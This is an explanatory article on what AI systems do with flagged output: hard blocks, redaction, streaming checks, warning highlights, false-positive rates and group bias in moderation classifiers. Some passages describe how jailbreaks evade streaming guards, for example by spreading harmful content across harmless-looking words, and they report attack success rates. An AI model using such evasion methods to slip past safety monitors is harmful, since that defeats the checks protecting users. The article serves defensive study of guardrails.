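# What a generative AI system should do with flagged output: removing, highlighting, rewriting and notifying

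## What happens after an output is flagged

*Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides a system such as a chatbot or writing assistant into an input module that receives the user's prompt, the language model, a toolchain of supporting software, and an output module that returns the answer. It places a safeguard in the output module. This kind of safeguard, called an *output guardrail*, is a check outside the generating model that inspects the model's output and can change what the user receives. When the check identifies an answer as disallowed or suspect, it raises a *flag*.

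The system's operator has to decide in advance what happens to a flagged answer. The system might delete the answer, mark it, rewrite it, or pass the request to another model. The operator also has to decide whether to tell the user that this happened. Both decisions are harder because checks also flag some acceptable answers by mistake. The system treats these *false positives* the same way it treats harmful answers.

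### One question through GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot that answers questions using the British government's published guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds it, launched it in the GOV.UK phone app in May 2026. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions since a quiet release on 26 March, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The team has published an unusual amount about how the system works, so readers can follow a question most of the way through it.

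Before any model reads a user's question, GOV.UK Chat searches the text for patterns that look like personal data, such as sixteen digits in a row. If it finds a phone number, email address or card number, it rejects the question and tells the user, according to the Government Digital Service's official transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*. A language model also checks whether the question is a jailbreak, meaning an attempt to trick the system into an inappropriate answer. A router then sorts the question by intent. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives greetings, requests for advice and genuine questions as examples, each with its own response strategy.

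For a genuine question, the system retrieves relevant passages of guidance, and one of Anthropic's Claude models writes an answer from them. The output guardrail, another call to a language model, then checks the answer against a list of rules on matters such as personal data, illegal activity and political rhetoric. According to the developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, this call returns "False | None" if the answer is fine, or "True" followed by the numbers of the rules it broke. The user sees the answer only if it passes.

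GDS added this check in 2024, after red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) found problems that the team did not think better prompts could fix. According to the design note from that July, *Output guardrails* (2024), the team chose to check all the rules in one model call rather than make a separate call for each. The single call was faster and cheaper but less transparent. The system would identify which rule an answer had broken, but the team chose to show users the same message in every case, partly to meet the deadline for a live pilot. The note also singled out the false positive rate as something to monitor, because wrongly withheld answers would make the service less useful.

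Which?, a British consumer organisation, tried the launched version with readers' tax questions. Its writer, Ruby Flanagan, asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate and got replies such as "I cannot give advice". On the third attempt, Flanagan got a message that the response did not meet the chatbot's content guidelines and that the question should be rephrased. Rephrasing did not help. The two kinds of refusal probably came from different parts of the system. The first is consistent with the router, which can reject a request for advice before the system writes an answer. The second implies that the system wrote an answer and the output check blocked it.

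GOV.UK Chat's check gives a yes or a no. Many other checks give a score, and the operator sets the threshold for flagging. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service rates text as Safe, Low, Medium or High severity in each of several categories. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, set it to flag anything at Medium or above. Flagging at Low would catch more harmful text but also more harmless text. Because operators choose the threshold, the same classifier can be stricter in one product than in another.

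### Guardrails, trained refusals and input checks

A model can also decline a request itself because its developer trained it to. The refusal is then the model's answer, and it passes the output check without being flagged, like any other harmless text. If an operator wants fewer refusals and a guardrail is causing them, changing its threshold or action may be enough. Reducing trained refusals requires changing the model or its instructions, or switching models.

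Studies do not always distinguish a model's refusal from a guardrail's block. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) ran 720 prompts with a "harmful" label and 250 benign ones through several configurations, and counted a prompt as "not answered" whether the model refused or the guardrail blocked. This is a fair measure of how often users got no answer, but an operator cannot use it to determine which component to adjust.

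Input checks judge the request before the model answers. As Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0*, an input guard does not observe what the model goes on to write. It may miss a jailbreak, or pass an innocent request whose answer drifts into operational detail halfway through. Input guards also sometimes flag an alarming request whose answer would have been harmless, perhaps because the model would have refused or redirected the user. *Safe responses matter* (2026) argues for guardrails that take the output into account, and gives examples in which a rival guard blocks benign answers to benign questions while its own guard lets them through. These examples were selected for the paper, so they can't establish how common the mistake is.

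Hu and colleagues compared a filter on the input, a filter on the response, and both together, blocking everything the filters flagged. They used two sets of prompts. Annotators wrote the first set of 1,250, OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them, and annotators labelled the prompts and answers by hand. The second set was 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset. On both sets, the response filter alone blocked the fewest useful answers. They attribute this partly to the model's training, because the model responded safely to many prompts that an input filter would have blocked. Using both filters let through less of the harmful text.

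Checking the output may be too late if the model can use tools, because it may already have sent an email or changed a file. Checking a complete answer also makes the user wait. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average, and the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users liked seeing the start of an answer while the system was still writing the rest, but that this would require redesigning some of the guardrails. HaloGuard 2.0 can avoid the wait by assigning a probability of harm to each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it, which takes about 0.37 milliseconds per token with 64 answers running at once. The system can then cut an answer off midway, although the user may already have read the first half.

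### The action and the notice

Once a flag exists, the operator has roughly seven options. Each leaves open what to tell the user.

| Action | What the user receives | What a notice could add |
|---|---|---|
| Show | The answer, unchanged | That the check flagged it |
| Highlight | The whole answer, with a visible mark or warning on the flagged text | The reason for the mark |
| Redact | The answer without the flagged part | That something is missing, and where |
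| Rewrite | A new version, meant to be acceptable and still useful | That this is not the original answer |
| Fall back | An answer from another model, often a less capable one | Which model answered |
| Ask | A question back, in place of an answer | Why the system needs to know more |
| Refuse | A fixed message, or nothing | That a check withheld an answer, and on what ground |

The action in the last row is a *hard block* when it follows a flag and removes the whole answer. A *restraint notice* is a message or data field informing the user that the system withheld or changed output, or used another model. A *hidden restriction* limits or weakens output without a restraint notice.

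Some actions are easier to hide from the user than others. Highlighting is hard to hide because the mark is itself a kind of notice. Users can tell that a hard block has left them without an answer, but a message like "something went wrong" would make them think the software had crashed. Rewriting and fallback are the easiest to hide, since the user still gets a fluent answer and has nothing to compare it with.

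GOV.UK Chat also asks clarifying questions and gives partial answers, but for other reasons. In its website pilot, GDS found that people sometimes phrased questions in ways the system couldn't answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer. The chatbot now asks what they meant, and GDS puts its answer rate for questions within its scope at 88%. It gives partial answers when the published guidance covers only some of what the user wants to know. An operator could use either technique after a flag. Asking makes most sense when the same wording could have a harmless or a harmful purpose.

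### Ten thousand answers

How much the choice of action matters depends on the mix of harmful and harmless answers among those flagged. In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary case, a system produces 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. Its check catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
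| Acceptable | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Of the 288 flags, 198 are false positives, or about 69%. This may look odd for a check that is right about 98% of acceptable answers, but acceptable answers outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, and a small share of a large number is still a lot. If *p* is the share of answers that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags, then

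$$\text{share of flags that are false} = \frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + pr}$$

The result depends heavily on *p*. If 1,000 of the 10,000 answers were harmful instead of 100, the same check would raise 900 correct flags and 180 false ones, so only 17% of its flags would be wrong. Researchers often fill their test sets with harmful material so that there is enough to measure, which makes a check look more trustworthy than it would among ordinary users. Hu and colleagues did this, and warn that their rates are not estimates for live traffic.

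The 2% assumption is not especially pessimistic. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested guardrails on medical questions, including two open models, Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma. Both blocked over 98% of the harmful queries, but Llama-Guard also blocked 6.4% of the benign clinical ones, and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. At those rates, with 98 of the example's 100 harmful answers caught, about 87% of Llama-Guard's flags and 57% of ShieldGemma's would be false. These percentages are rough because the medical tests counted queries rather than answers and used a different mix.

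Better classifiers will reduce mistakes but can't always eliminate them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite string of text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. No such algorithm exists for some policies, though one does for simple policies such as "no sixteen-digit numbers". The theorem doesn't give an error rate.

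If engineers halved the false positive rate to 1%, 99 of the 198 good answers now lost to a hard block would be saved. Highlighting flagged answers instead of blocking them would keep all 198 readable without changing the classifier. But it would also show users the 90 harmful answers, with a warning attached, which is unacceptable for some kinds of harm. The choice of action matters as much as the classifier's accuracy because it determines what happens to all 288 flagged answers, whether or not they were flagged correctly. It has no effect on the ten harmful answers that the classifier missed.

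### Usefulness and Harmful Exposure

Hu and colleagues propose two measures for comparing whole systems, based on what finally reaches the user. They count in turns, where a turn is one prompt and whatever comes back. *Usefulness* is the share of all turns that end with the user being shown a harmless and relevant response. *Harmful Exposure* is the share of all turns that end with the user being shown a harmful one.

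Assume for simplicity that all 9,900 acceptable answers are relevant. The effect of a hard block is then:

| | Usefulness | Harmful Exposure | Blocked turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 99.00% | 1.00% | 0% |
| Hard block on every flag | 97.02% | 0.10% | 2.88% |

The block removes nine-tenths of the harm and lowers Usefulness by about two points. The system withholds 198 good answers to stop 90 bad ones, or 2.2 good answers for each bad one. That tradeoff would be well worth making if the bad answers were working instructions for a weapon, but not if they were mildly rude.

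The whole loss of Usefulness comes from the false positives. The 90 correct blocks don't lower it, because a harmful answer never counted as useful, so Hu and colleagues slightly overstate their point when they write that "every block spends Usefulness". Their underlying point holds, because a filter can only remove answers. No hard block, however accurate, can raise Usefulness above the 99% that the system had without it. Rewriting can, because it may turn a harmful answer into a useful one.

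Their false positive measure differs from the one in the example. They count every harmless *prompt* that ends in a hard block as a false positive, even if the answer itself was harmful. Their reason is that a customer with a reasonable question got no answer.

A good refusal from the model can add to Usefulness, while a hard block on the same turn never does. Responses are rated for relevance from 1 to 3 and count as relevant at 2 or above. A refusal of a harmful request earns a 3 if it gives reasons specific to that request and suggests a safe alternative. A generic refusal that ignores what the user asked earns a 1.

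Neither measure includes what the user is told. A rewritten answer gets the same score whether or not the user knows it was rewritten, and a block gets the same score whether the message gives the true reason or falsely reports a technical fault.

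## Removing flagged text

An operator that removes flagged text has to decide how much to remove and when. It can block the whole answer or redact only the flagged part. If the answer is already streaming to the user, the system can also stop it midway, and some applications can retract text already shown.

### Blocking the whole answer

A hard block is the simplest way to remove flagged text. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes how it works in Azure OpenAI Service, which companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. When the filter flags a finished answer, the company's application normally receives no text, only a data field with the value "content_filter" instead of "stop". Occasionally, the application receives part of a long answer.

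Microsoft leaves it to the application's developer to turn that field into something the user can read. One developer might explain that a filter withheld the answer, while another might show an empty box.

The main argument for redaction is that a hard block also removes the text that wasn't flagged. If a check flags one sentence in a 600-word answer about a medication, the user loses all 600 words.

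### Cutting out part of an answer

IBM's watsonx platform, which companies use to run language models, has a filter of this kind. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* explains that the filter splits the model's output into sentences. A classifier then scores each sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain hate speech, abuse or profanity. If the score reaches the operator's threshold, the filter replaces the flagged text with a fixed message:

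> [Potentially harmful text removed]

The filter also checks the user's prompt. If it flags the prompt, the model never receives it, and the user sees a different message in place of an answer:

> [The input was rejected as inappropriate]

The user can tell from these messages whether the problem was in the question or the answer, but not which rule was involved. A separate filter checks for personal data such as phone numbers and email addresses. Operators can switch it on or off, but IBM has fixed its threshold at 0.8.

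AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lets operators choose between blocking and masking when its guardrail finds personal data. Masking replaces a name with a tag such as "NAME-1", so the reader can tell what kind of information is missing.

Redaction works well on a phone number. Suppose a heating company's assistant writes this summary for an engineer:

> Maria Lopez (07700 900123) says the boiler lost pressure twice last week. She will be home after 2 pm on Thursday.

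With the number masked, it becomes:

> Maria Lopez ([PHONE]) says the boiler lost pressure twice last week. She will be home after 2 pm on Thursday.

Without the number, the engineer still learns what is wrong and when to visit. Nothing else in the summary depends on the number, and software can easily find where it starts and ends.

Most harmful content is more entangled with the text around it. Suppose a user asks about cleaning a bathroom and the model writes:

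> People sometimes mix bleach and vinegar to get a stronger cleaner. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which can kill you in a small room. Open a window and rinse the surface with water.

A classifier that scores one sentence at a time could easily flag the middle sentence, because it is the only one that mentions killing anyone. Without it, the answer reads:

> People sometimes mix bleach and vinegar to get a stronger cleaner. Open a window and rinse the surface with water.

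The filter has turned a warning into instructions. With a message like IBM's in the gap, the user would at least know that something was missing, but few people would guess that the "potentially harmful" text was the safety warning. Running the same check again wouldn't help, because each remaining sentence looks harmless by itself.

Redaction can also fail because the remaining text reveals what was removed. "The complaint came from [NAME], the only nurse on the ward that night" identifies the nurse to everyone who works there. Likewise, someone who receives a ten-step recipe for a poison with step six removed knows which step to look up.

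### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Many chatbots stream their answers, showing text as the model produces it. This makes removal harder because the system must either make the user wait or show text it hasn't finished checking.

| When the check runs | What the user sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| After the whole answer | Nothing, then everything at once | The wait |
| On each piece, before display | Text arriving in pieces, slightly late | The check can't use what comes later |
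| In the background, after display | A smooth stream that may suddenly stop | The user may already have read the harmful part |

LiteLLM is a program that passes requests between applications and models. According to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, by default it withholds the stream until the complete response passes one scan, then delivers everything "in one burst". With a system as slow as GOV.UK Chat, the user would see a blank space for several seconds.

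Microsoft offers the other two approaches. By default, its service collects text in a buffer, checks it and releases it in chunks. The alternative, called Asynchronous Filter, sends each token immediately and runs the check in the background. In *Content streaming*, Microsoft guarantees a flag within roughly 1,000 characters (about 170 words) of the offending text. In its example, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude", and after the stream begins, the filter flags nearly 1,000 characters as protected material.

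At that point the service stops sending text, but it cannot erase what the application has already displayed. Microsoft strongly recommends that developers use the service's signals to erase it themselves, for example by redacting the flagged text. If they don't, the answer breaks off and the flagged text stays on screen. Even if the application removes the text quickly, some users may already have read it or taken a screenshot. Users will notice when text vanishes, but they may not know why unless the application adds a notice.

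AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar background mode and warns that it does not support masking sensitive information. Masking a phone number, for example, is of little use after the user has seen it.

Checking each piece of text before display avoids late retractions, but the check has to judge an unfinished answer. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that has reached the words "how to overdose". The answer might go on to list methods, or it might be about preventing overdoses. A check that runs on every token could stop it at "overdose" in either case. Such a check could also miss harmful content in a jailbreak, because jailbreaks can spread that content across words that look harmless individually.

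Repeated checks also give the system more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an answer has 16 sentences, the system checks after each one, and each check has a 0.5% chance of wrongly raising a flag. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that a perfectly good answer gets interrupted is

$$1 - 0.995^{16} \approx 7.7\%$$

In practice, a check's mistakes on different sentences won't be independent, since a sensitive topic tends to stay sensitive from one sentence to the next. But a check that seems very accurate on single sentences can still interrupt many good answers.

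*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the delay by keeping the display one sentence behind the model. While the model writes the next sentence, a guard checks the answer so far, and the user sees only text that has passed. Each check takes 36 milliseconds. In a simulation with answers averaging 16 pieces, pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds. At most of the speeds tested, running the checks while the model wrote added only 36 milliseconds, because the model took longer to write a piece than the guard took to check one.

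Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. At that rate, it would interrupt about 734 of the 9,900 acceptable answers in the earlier example, compared with 198 for the hypothetical check. The comparison is a bit unfair to SentGuard, because safety test sets contain far more sensitive material than ordinary traffic.

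Guards designed for complete answers can do much worse on unfinished ones. One of the five test sets, which Yu and colleagues built, includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer. On that set, Meta's Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 59% of the safe responses at some point. SentGuard had an advantage on this set because its training data came from the same collection.

### Predicting the rest of the answer

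A guard can make up for some of the missing context by predicting it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, which estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer would be. It intervened on time more often than a comparable guard trained to spot the point where an answer becomes unsafe. But a guard that acts on a forecast can stop an answer that would never have become harmful.

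FreoStream uses prediction for nearly the opposite purpose, which is to rescue good answers from hasty flags. It works in three steps:

1. A small, fast guard judges every token as the model writes it.
2. If the guard flags a token, a second model, built from the same guard, predicts a summary of what will probably come next. It then reasons about the text so far together with that prediction, and gives its own verdict.
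3. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

To test this, Wang and colleagues collected answers from two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Some answered prompts from four public test sets that sounded alarming but were benign, and others answered harmful requests disguised with four jailbreak techniques. The team discarded answers in which the model had refused, so that the scores would mainly reflect the guard. For GPT-4o, this left 3,597 answers to benign prompts and 1,348 to jailbreaks. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged whether each final response was a refusal, or whether the attack had succeeded. The table gives averages over the four benign sets and the four attacks.

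| Guard | What it judges | Benign prompts refused (GPT-4o / DeepSeek-R1) | Attacks that succeeded (GPT-4o / DeepSeek-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion parameters | Each token | 28% / 19% | 17% / 9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters | Each token | 11% / 11% | 24% / 16% |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6 billion parameters | Prompt and whole answer | 11% / 13% | 22% / 12% |
| FreoStream | Each token, plus a prediction after a flag | 7% / 9% | 13% / 6% |

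FreoStream builds on the smaller Qwen guard, so the prediction step and some extra training cut that guard's mistaken refusals by half or more. FreoStream also had better averages than YuFeng-XGuard, which assessed the complete answer, so waiting for the full text evidently doesn't guarantee a better judgement.

Wang and colleagues also tested the system with each of its two main components removed. Without the prediction step, refusals of benign prompts to GPT-4o rose from 7.2% to 28.7%, while the success rate of attacks hardly changed. Without the extra training, refusals stayed about the same, but the success rate of attacks rose from 12.5% to 17.1%.

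The extra training is less novel than it may look. It combines a training signal from ordinary safety labels, *g*, with the part of a second signal, from the reasoning examples, that points in the same direction. That part is some multiple of *g*, say *cg*, so the total is

$$g + cg = (1 + c)g$$

This changes the size of each training step but not its direction. So the better resistance to jailbreaks may come mostly from the additional safety training rather than from anything the fast guard learned about reasoning.

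There are other reasons for caution. The training data included two of the four jailbreak techniques in the test, as well as prompts from the same family as one of the benign sets. FreoStream still beat the guard it was built on against the two unfamiliar techniques. On GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate from 4.0% to 2.3% for one and from 36.3% to 27.4% for the other. Its performance was also uneven, and with DeepSeek-R1 it still refused 24% of the prompts in the hardest benign set.

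FreoStream doesn't remove the timing problem either. The main model keeps writing while the second model reasons, which can take up to 1,024 tokens. During that time, an application has to hold back the new text or risk showing something it must later retract. The total running time was close to that of the original guard, but it doesn't measure how much harmful text might reach the screen before the verdict.

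### Whose text gets removed by mistake

An average rate of mistaken flags can hide large differences between groups of people. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited three guardrails and four pretraining filters, which developers use to remove unwanted text from training data. They ran all seven on more than 300,000 sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

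The guardrails often disagreed. The audit measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other, but Llama Guard scored only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Whether a sentence is removed can therefore depend heavily on which guardrail the operator chose.

The guardrails also flagged mentions of some groups much more often than others:

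| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europe | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

These rates are high partly because they cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one pretraining filter had already flagged. The differences between groups are also hard to interpret. One filter, a list of sexual words, matched 99.3% of the Central American sentences but only 46.4% of the Western European ones, so the guardrails may have been reacting to sexual vocabulary rather than to the region. To separate the two, an audit would need pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

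Stranisci and colleagues then had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of what the filters flagged. For example, one filter had flagged a sentence describing how doctors examine warts, and Qwen3Guard had labelled it "controversial", but the students would have kept it. Other choices are more debatable, such as their recommendation to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad on the ground that removing it could leave sex workers unrepresented. The sample deliberately included extra cases where filters and guardrails disagreed, so the 91.3% is not an estimate of how often guardrails are wrong in general.

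Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied the narrower problem of reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. They used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs (the n-word, the f-word and the b-word). At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post. About 59% of the uses were reclaimed and the rest were derogatory.

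Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems, four general-purpose language models, and Perspective API, an older moderation tool. Agreement with the community's labels was poor, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use. For the n-word, nearly every system agreed with the community less than chance would predict, so these mistakes would affect Black users most.

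Explaining reclaimed language to a system helped, but only crudely. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy for Google's ShieldGemma stating that reclaimed use was not a violation. The model's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the effect was a bit like raising the threshold for flagging posts.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group in question, but the basic prompt for the language models didn't mention this. WildGuard's developers also built it mainly for conversations with chatbots, and both audits used text from the web rather than model output. A chatbot doesn't belong to any of these communities, so the closest equivalent would be a user who asks it to edit their own post or quote a song. A hard block would withhold the whole edited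 post from that user, while redaction would remove only the flagged word.

### When no exposure is acceptable

Despite these mistakes, removal is sometimes clearly the right choice. A hard block before display keeps the user from seeing any of a flagged answer, whereas a rewrite may retain parts of it. If the answer contains working instructions for a nerve agent, or the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, no later correction can undo the exposure. If showing one such answer does as much damage as withholding 1,000 good ones, blocking is worthwhile even when only one flag in 500 is correct.

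For content like this, the check has to finish before the user sees anything. Microsoft recommends its buffered mode for applications that need maximum safety or can't remove text after displaying it, such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the background mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants.

A strict operator also has to consider harmful answers that are never flagged. Lowering the threshold will catch some of them, but others may get through because the check didn't run. According to Microsoft, if its filter is down or takes too long, the service sends the answer unfiltered, with an error message in the accompanying data. That is a reasonable default for most products, but an application that can't risk any exposure needs to check for the error and withhold the answer itself.

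## Highlighting flagged text and adding warnings

Highlighting removes nothing, so in the earlier example of 10,000 answers, Usefulness would stay at 99% and Harmful Exposure at 1%, the same as with no check. Any benefit has to come from how readers respond to the mark.

### Turning a score into a mark

The system first has to find the *span*, the stretch of text to mark. When the concern is possible falsehoods, the method that takes the least computation uses the model's own probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a low probability for the token it picks can mean that the token is a guess.

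Other methods take more work. The detector in *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) samples several responses and uses the variation between them to find doubtful spans. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) trains a classifier to label each token as hallucinated (made up by the model) or not. An operator can also prompt a second model to mark the errors. In *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), the model receives a question, a reference passage and an answer, with instructions to put tags around the wrong words.

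The operator then decides which scores get which colours. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) coloured each measurement in an AI search tool's answers red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less, and green otherwise. They had to use GPT-3 because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for the newer GPT-3.5. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) used red for tokens with a log probability below −1 (a probability of about 37%) and pink for other tokens below −0.5 (about 61%).

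More colours aren't necessarily better. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024), participants liked a design that coloured every phrase by its factuality score, although the researchers had made up the scores. But Spatharioti and colleagues found in pilots that schemes with more than two colours were less effective.

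Users can't tell from a colour alone what is wrong with the text, so some systems add a label or a short reason. A stronger option is to cover the flagged passage with a warning screen that shows the kind of content it contains. The user has to click to see the text.

### False text and harmful text

Suppose an assistant writes that a museum opens at 9 am, and the system marks "9 am" in red. The reader can then check the time on the museum's website, which takes a minute and can prevent a wasted trip if the time is wrong.

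If the system highlights a step in working instructions for a nerve agent, the reader still has the instructions. They are dangerous because they are correct, so checking them won't reduce the danger. The highlight may even help someone who wants to misuse them by showing which step matters most.

A warning screen can be useful when only the reader is at risk. For example, it lets someone reading an AI-written war story choose to skip a torture scene. But it would do little to stop a stalker who had asked for a victim's address.

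Some text is both false and harmful. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed some participants an answer that wrongly gave the usual starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, as 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. Marking the dose might prevent an injury, because the reader can check it with a pharmacist.

The system needs to show what kind of problem it flagged. In the earlier bathroom-cleaning example, highlighting would keep the chlorine gas warning that redaction deleted. But if a harm classifier coloured the warning red and the reader took red to mean "possibly false", they might dismiss a warning that could save their life.

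No published experiment appears to have tested highlighting harmful text written by a model, or putting a warning screen in front of it. Researchers have tested marks and labels on car measurements, exam questions, search results and computer code, where the danger is that the model is wrong. Nobody knows whether a red mark makes people less likely to follow a dangerous instruction, makes no difference, or helps them find it.

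### Do marks help people catch mistakes?

The most encouraging result comes from Spatharioti and colleagues. They asked 120 people to compare three pairs of SUVs on the ratio of cargo space to length, using the AI search tool. For the first two pairs, the tool gave mostly correct figures. For the third, its first answer often contained a wrong figure, which the highlighting marked as low confidence. The share of people who chose the right car on the third task was:

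| What participants saw | Correct choice |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 26% |
| Red on low-confidence numbers | 53% |
| Red on low-confidence numbers, green on the rest | 58% |

The highlighting worked by getting people to ask follow-up questions. Among those who had put the whole comparison into their first question, 15 of the 31 who saw highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up on the third task, compared with 2 of the 19 who did not see it.

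The experiment's conditions strongly favoured highlighting, though. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question of the third task. The red marks therefore fell where errors were likely, and anyone who asked again could expect a correct answer, whereas an ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake.

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested how much detail a mark should carry. Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents, using AI-written answers into which the researchers had inserted errors. They could open the documents to check. Each person worked through 80 answers, 20 with each design:

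| Design | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No marks | 78.1% |
| One colour for any suspect sentence | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Different colours plus written reasons | 86.9% |

All three kinds of marking worked better than no marking, but the differences among the three were too small to be sure of. Participants ranked the version with reasons as the most useful, even though it didn't improve their scores over colours alone. With it, they also opened the source documents about 9 times per 20 answers instead of 12. Some said the reasons saved them effort, so they may have been reading those instead of checking the sources. This evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to choose a design just because users like it.

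In this experiment, GPT-5 flagged all 104 sentences that contained errors and only 19 of the 501 that didn't, so about 15% of its flags were wrong. But GPT-5 had also written the answers. The share of wrong flags would also be larger if errors were rarer than they were here, where 17% of the sentences contained them.

### Doubting everything

A mark is most useful if it makes people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. Bo and colleagues tested this with 397 people, who answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers showed good and bad advice equally often. Some participants saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted, and others saw it with a fixed disclaimer reminding them to verify the information.

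For the logic questions, the table covers only the cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took good advice | 66% | 71% | 52% |
| Rejected bad advice | 44% | 56% | 62% |

Highlighting helped people reject bad advice, but they also seemed to reject more of the good advice. The second change was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. If both are real, whether highlighting helps depends on how often the advice is good. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the advice is good. Highlighting leads to more correct decisions than plain advice only if

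$$0.52q + 0.62(1-q) > 0.66q + 0.44(1-q)$$

which works out to *q* below about 56%. If these rates held for a model that was usually right, highlighting would do more harm than good.

Participants who saw highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they were wrong about whether to follow the advice than when they were right. The simple disclaimer did better on these questions. In the bean task, nothing clearly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

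A much larger experiment, reported in Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), also found a general loss of trust. Li and Aral showed AI-generated search results to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Highlighting low-confidence passages in orange reduced people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them. Adding green for high-confidence passages weakened the effect but didn't remove it. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust "whether that confidence is high or low", which slightly overstates their findings because no participants saw green highlighting alone.

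People in the highlighting group also spent less time on the results, whereas Spatharioti and colleagues found that marks led to more searching. The tasks may explain the difference. The SUV shoppers needed the right number to make a choice and could easily ask again. Li and Aral's participants only had to rate what they saw, so they had little reason to continue once they distrusted it. An operator who wants people to check marked text should probably make checking easy, for example by putting a link to the source beside the mark.

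### When the wrong words are marked

A model's uncertainty about a word is often unrelated to whether the word is wrong. When a model names a new function in a program, many names would work, so each has a low probability. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, give an example in which highlighting low-probability text marks a harmless function name and misses the bug, a "1" that should be "−1".

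A study compared two kinds of highlighting by giving 30 programmers up to ten minutes to fix AI-written code in each of three tasks. One kind marked tokens with a low probability, and the other marked tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

| | No highlighting | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |
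| Automated tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Highlighting low-probability code gave no benefit over showing the code plain. Highlighting the code that people were likely to edit made them faster than highlighting low-probability code did, although the differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. But the likely edits were identified by watching nine other programmers fix the same code, which is close to having the answers in advance. A real product would have to predict the edits to code that nobody had yet corrected.

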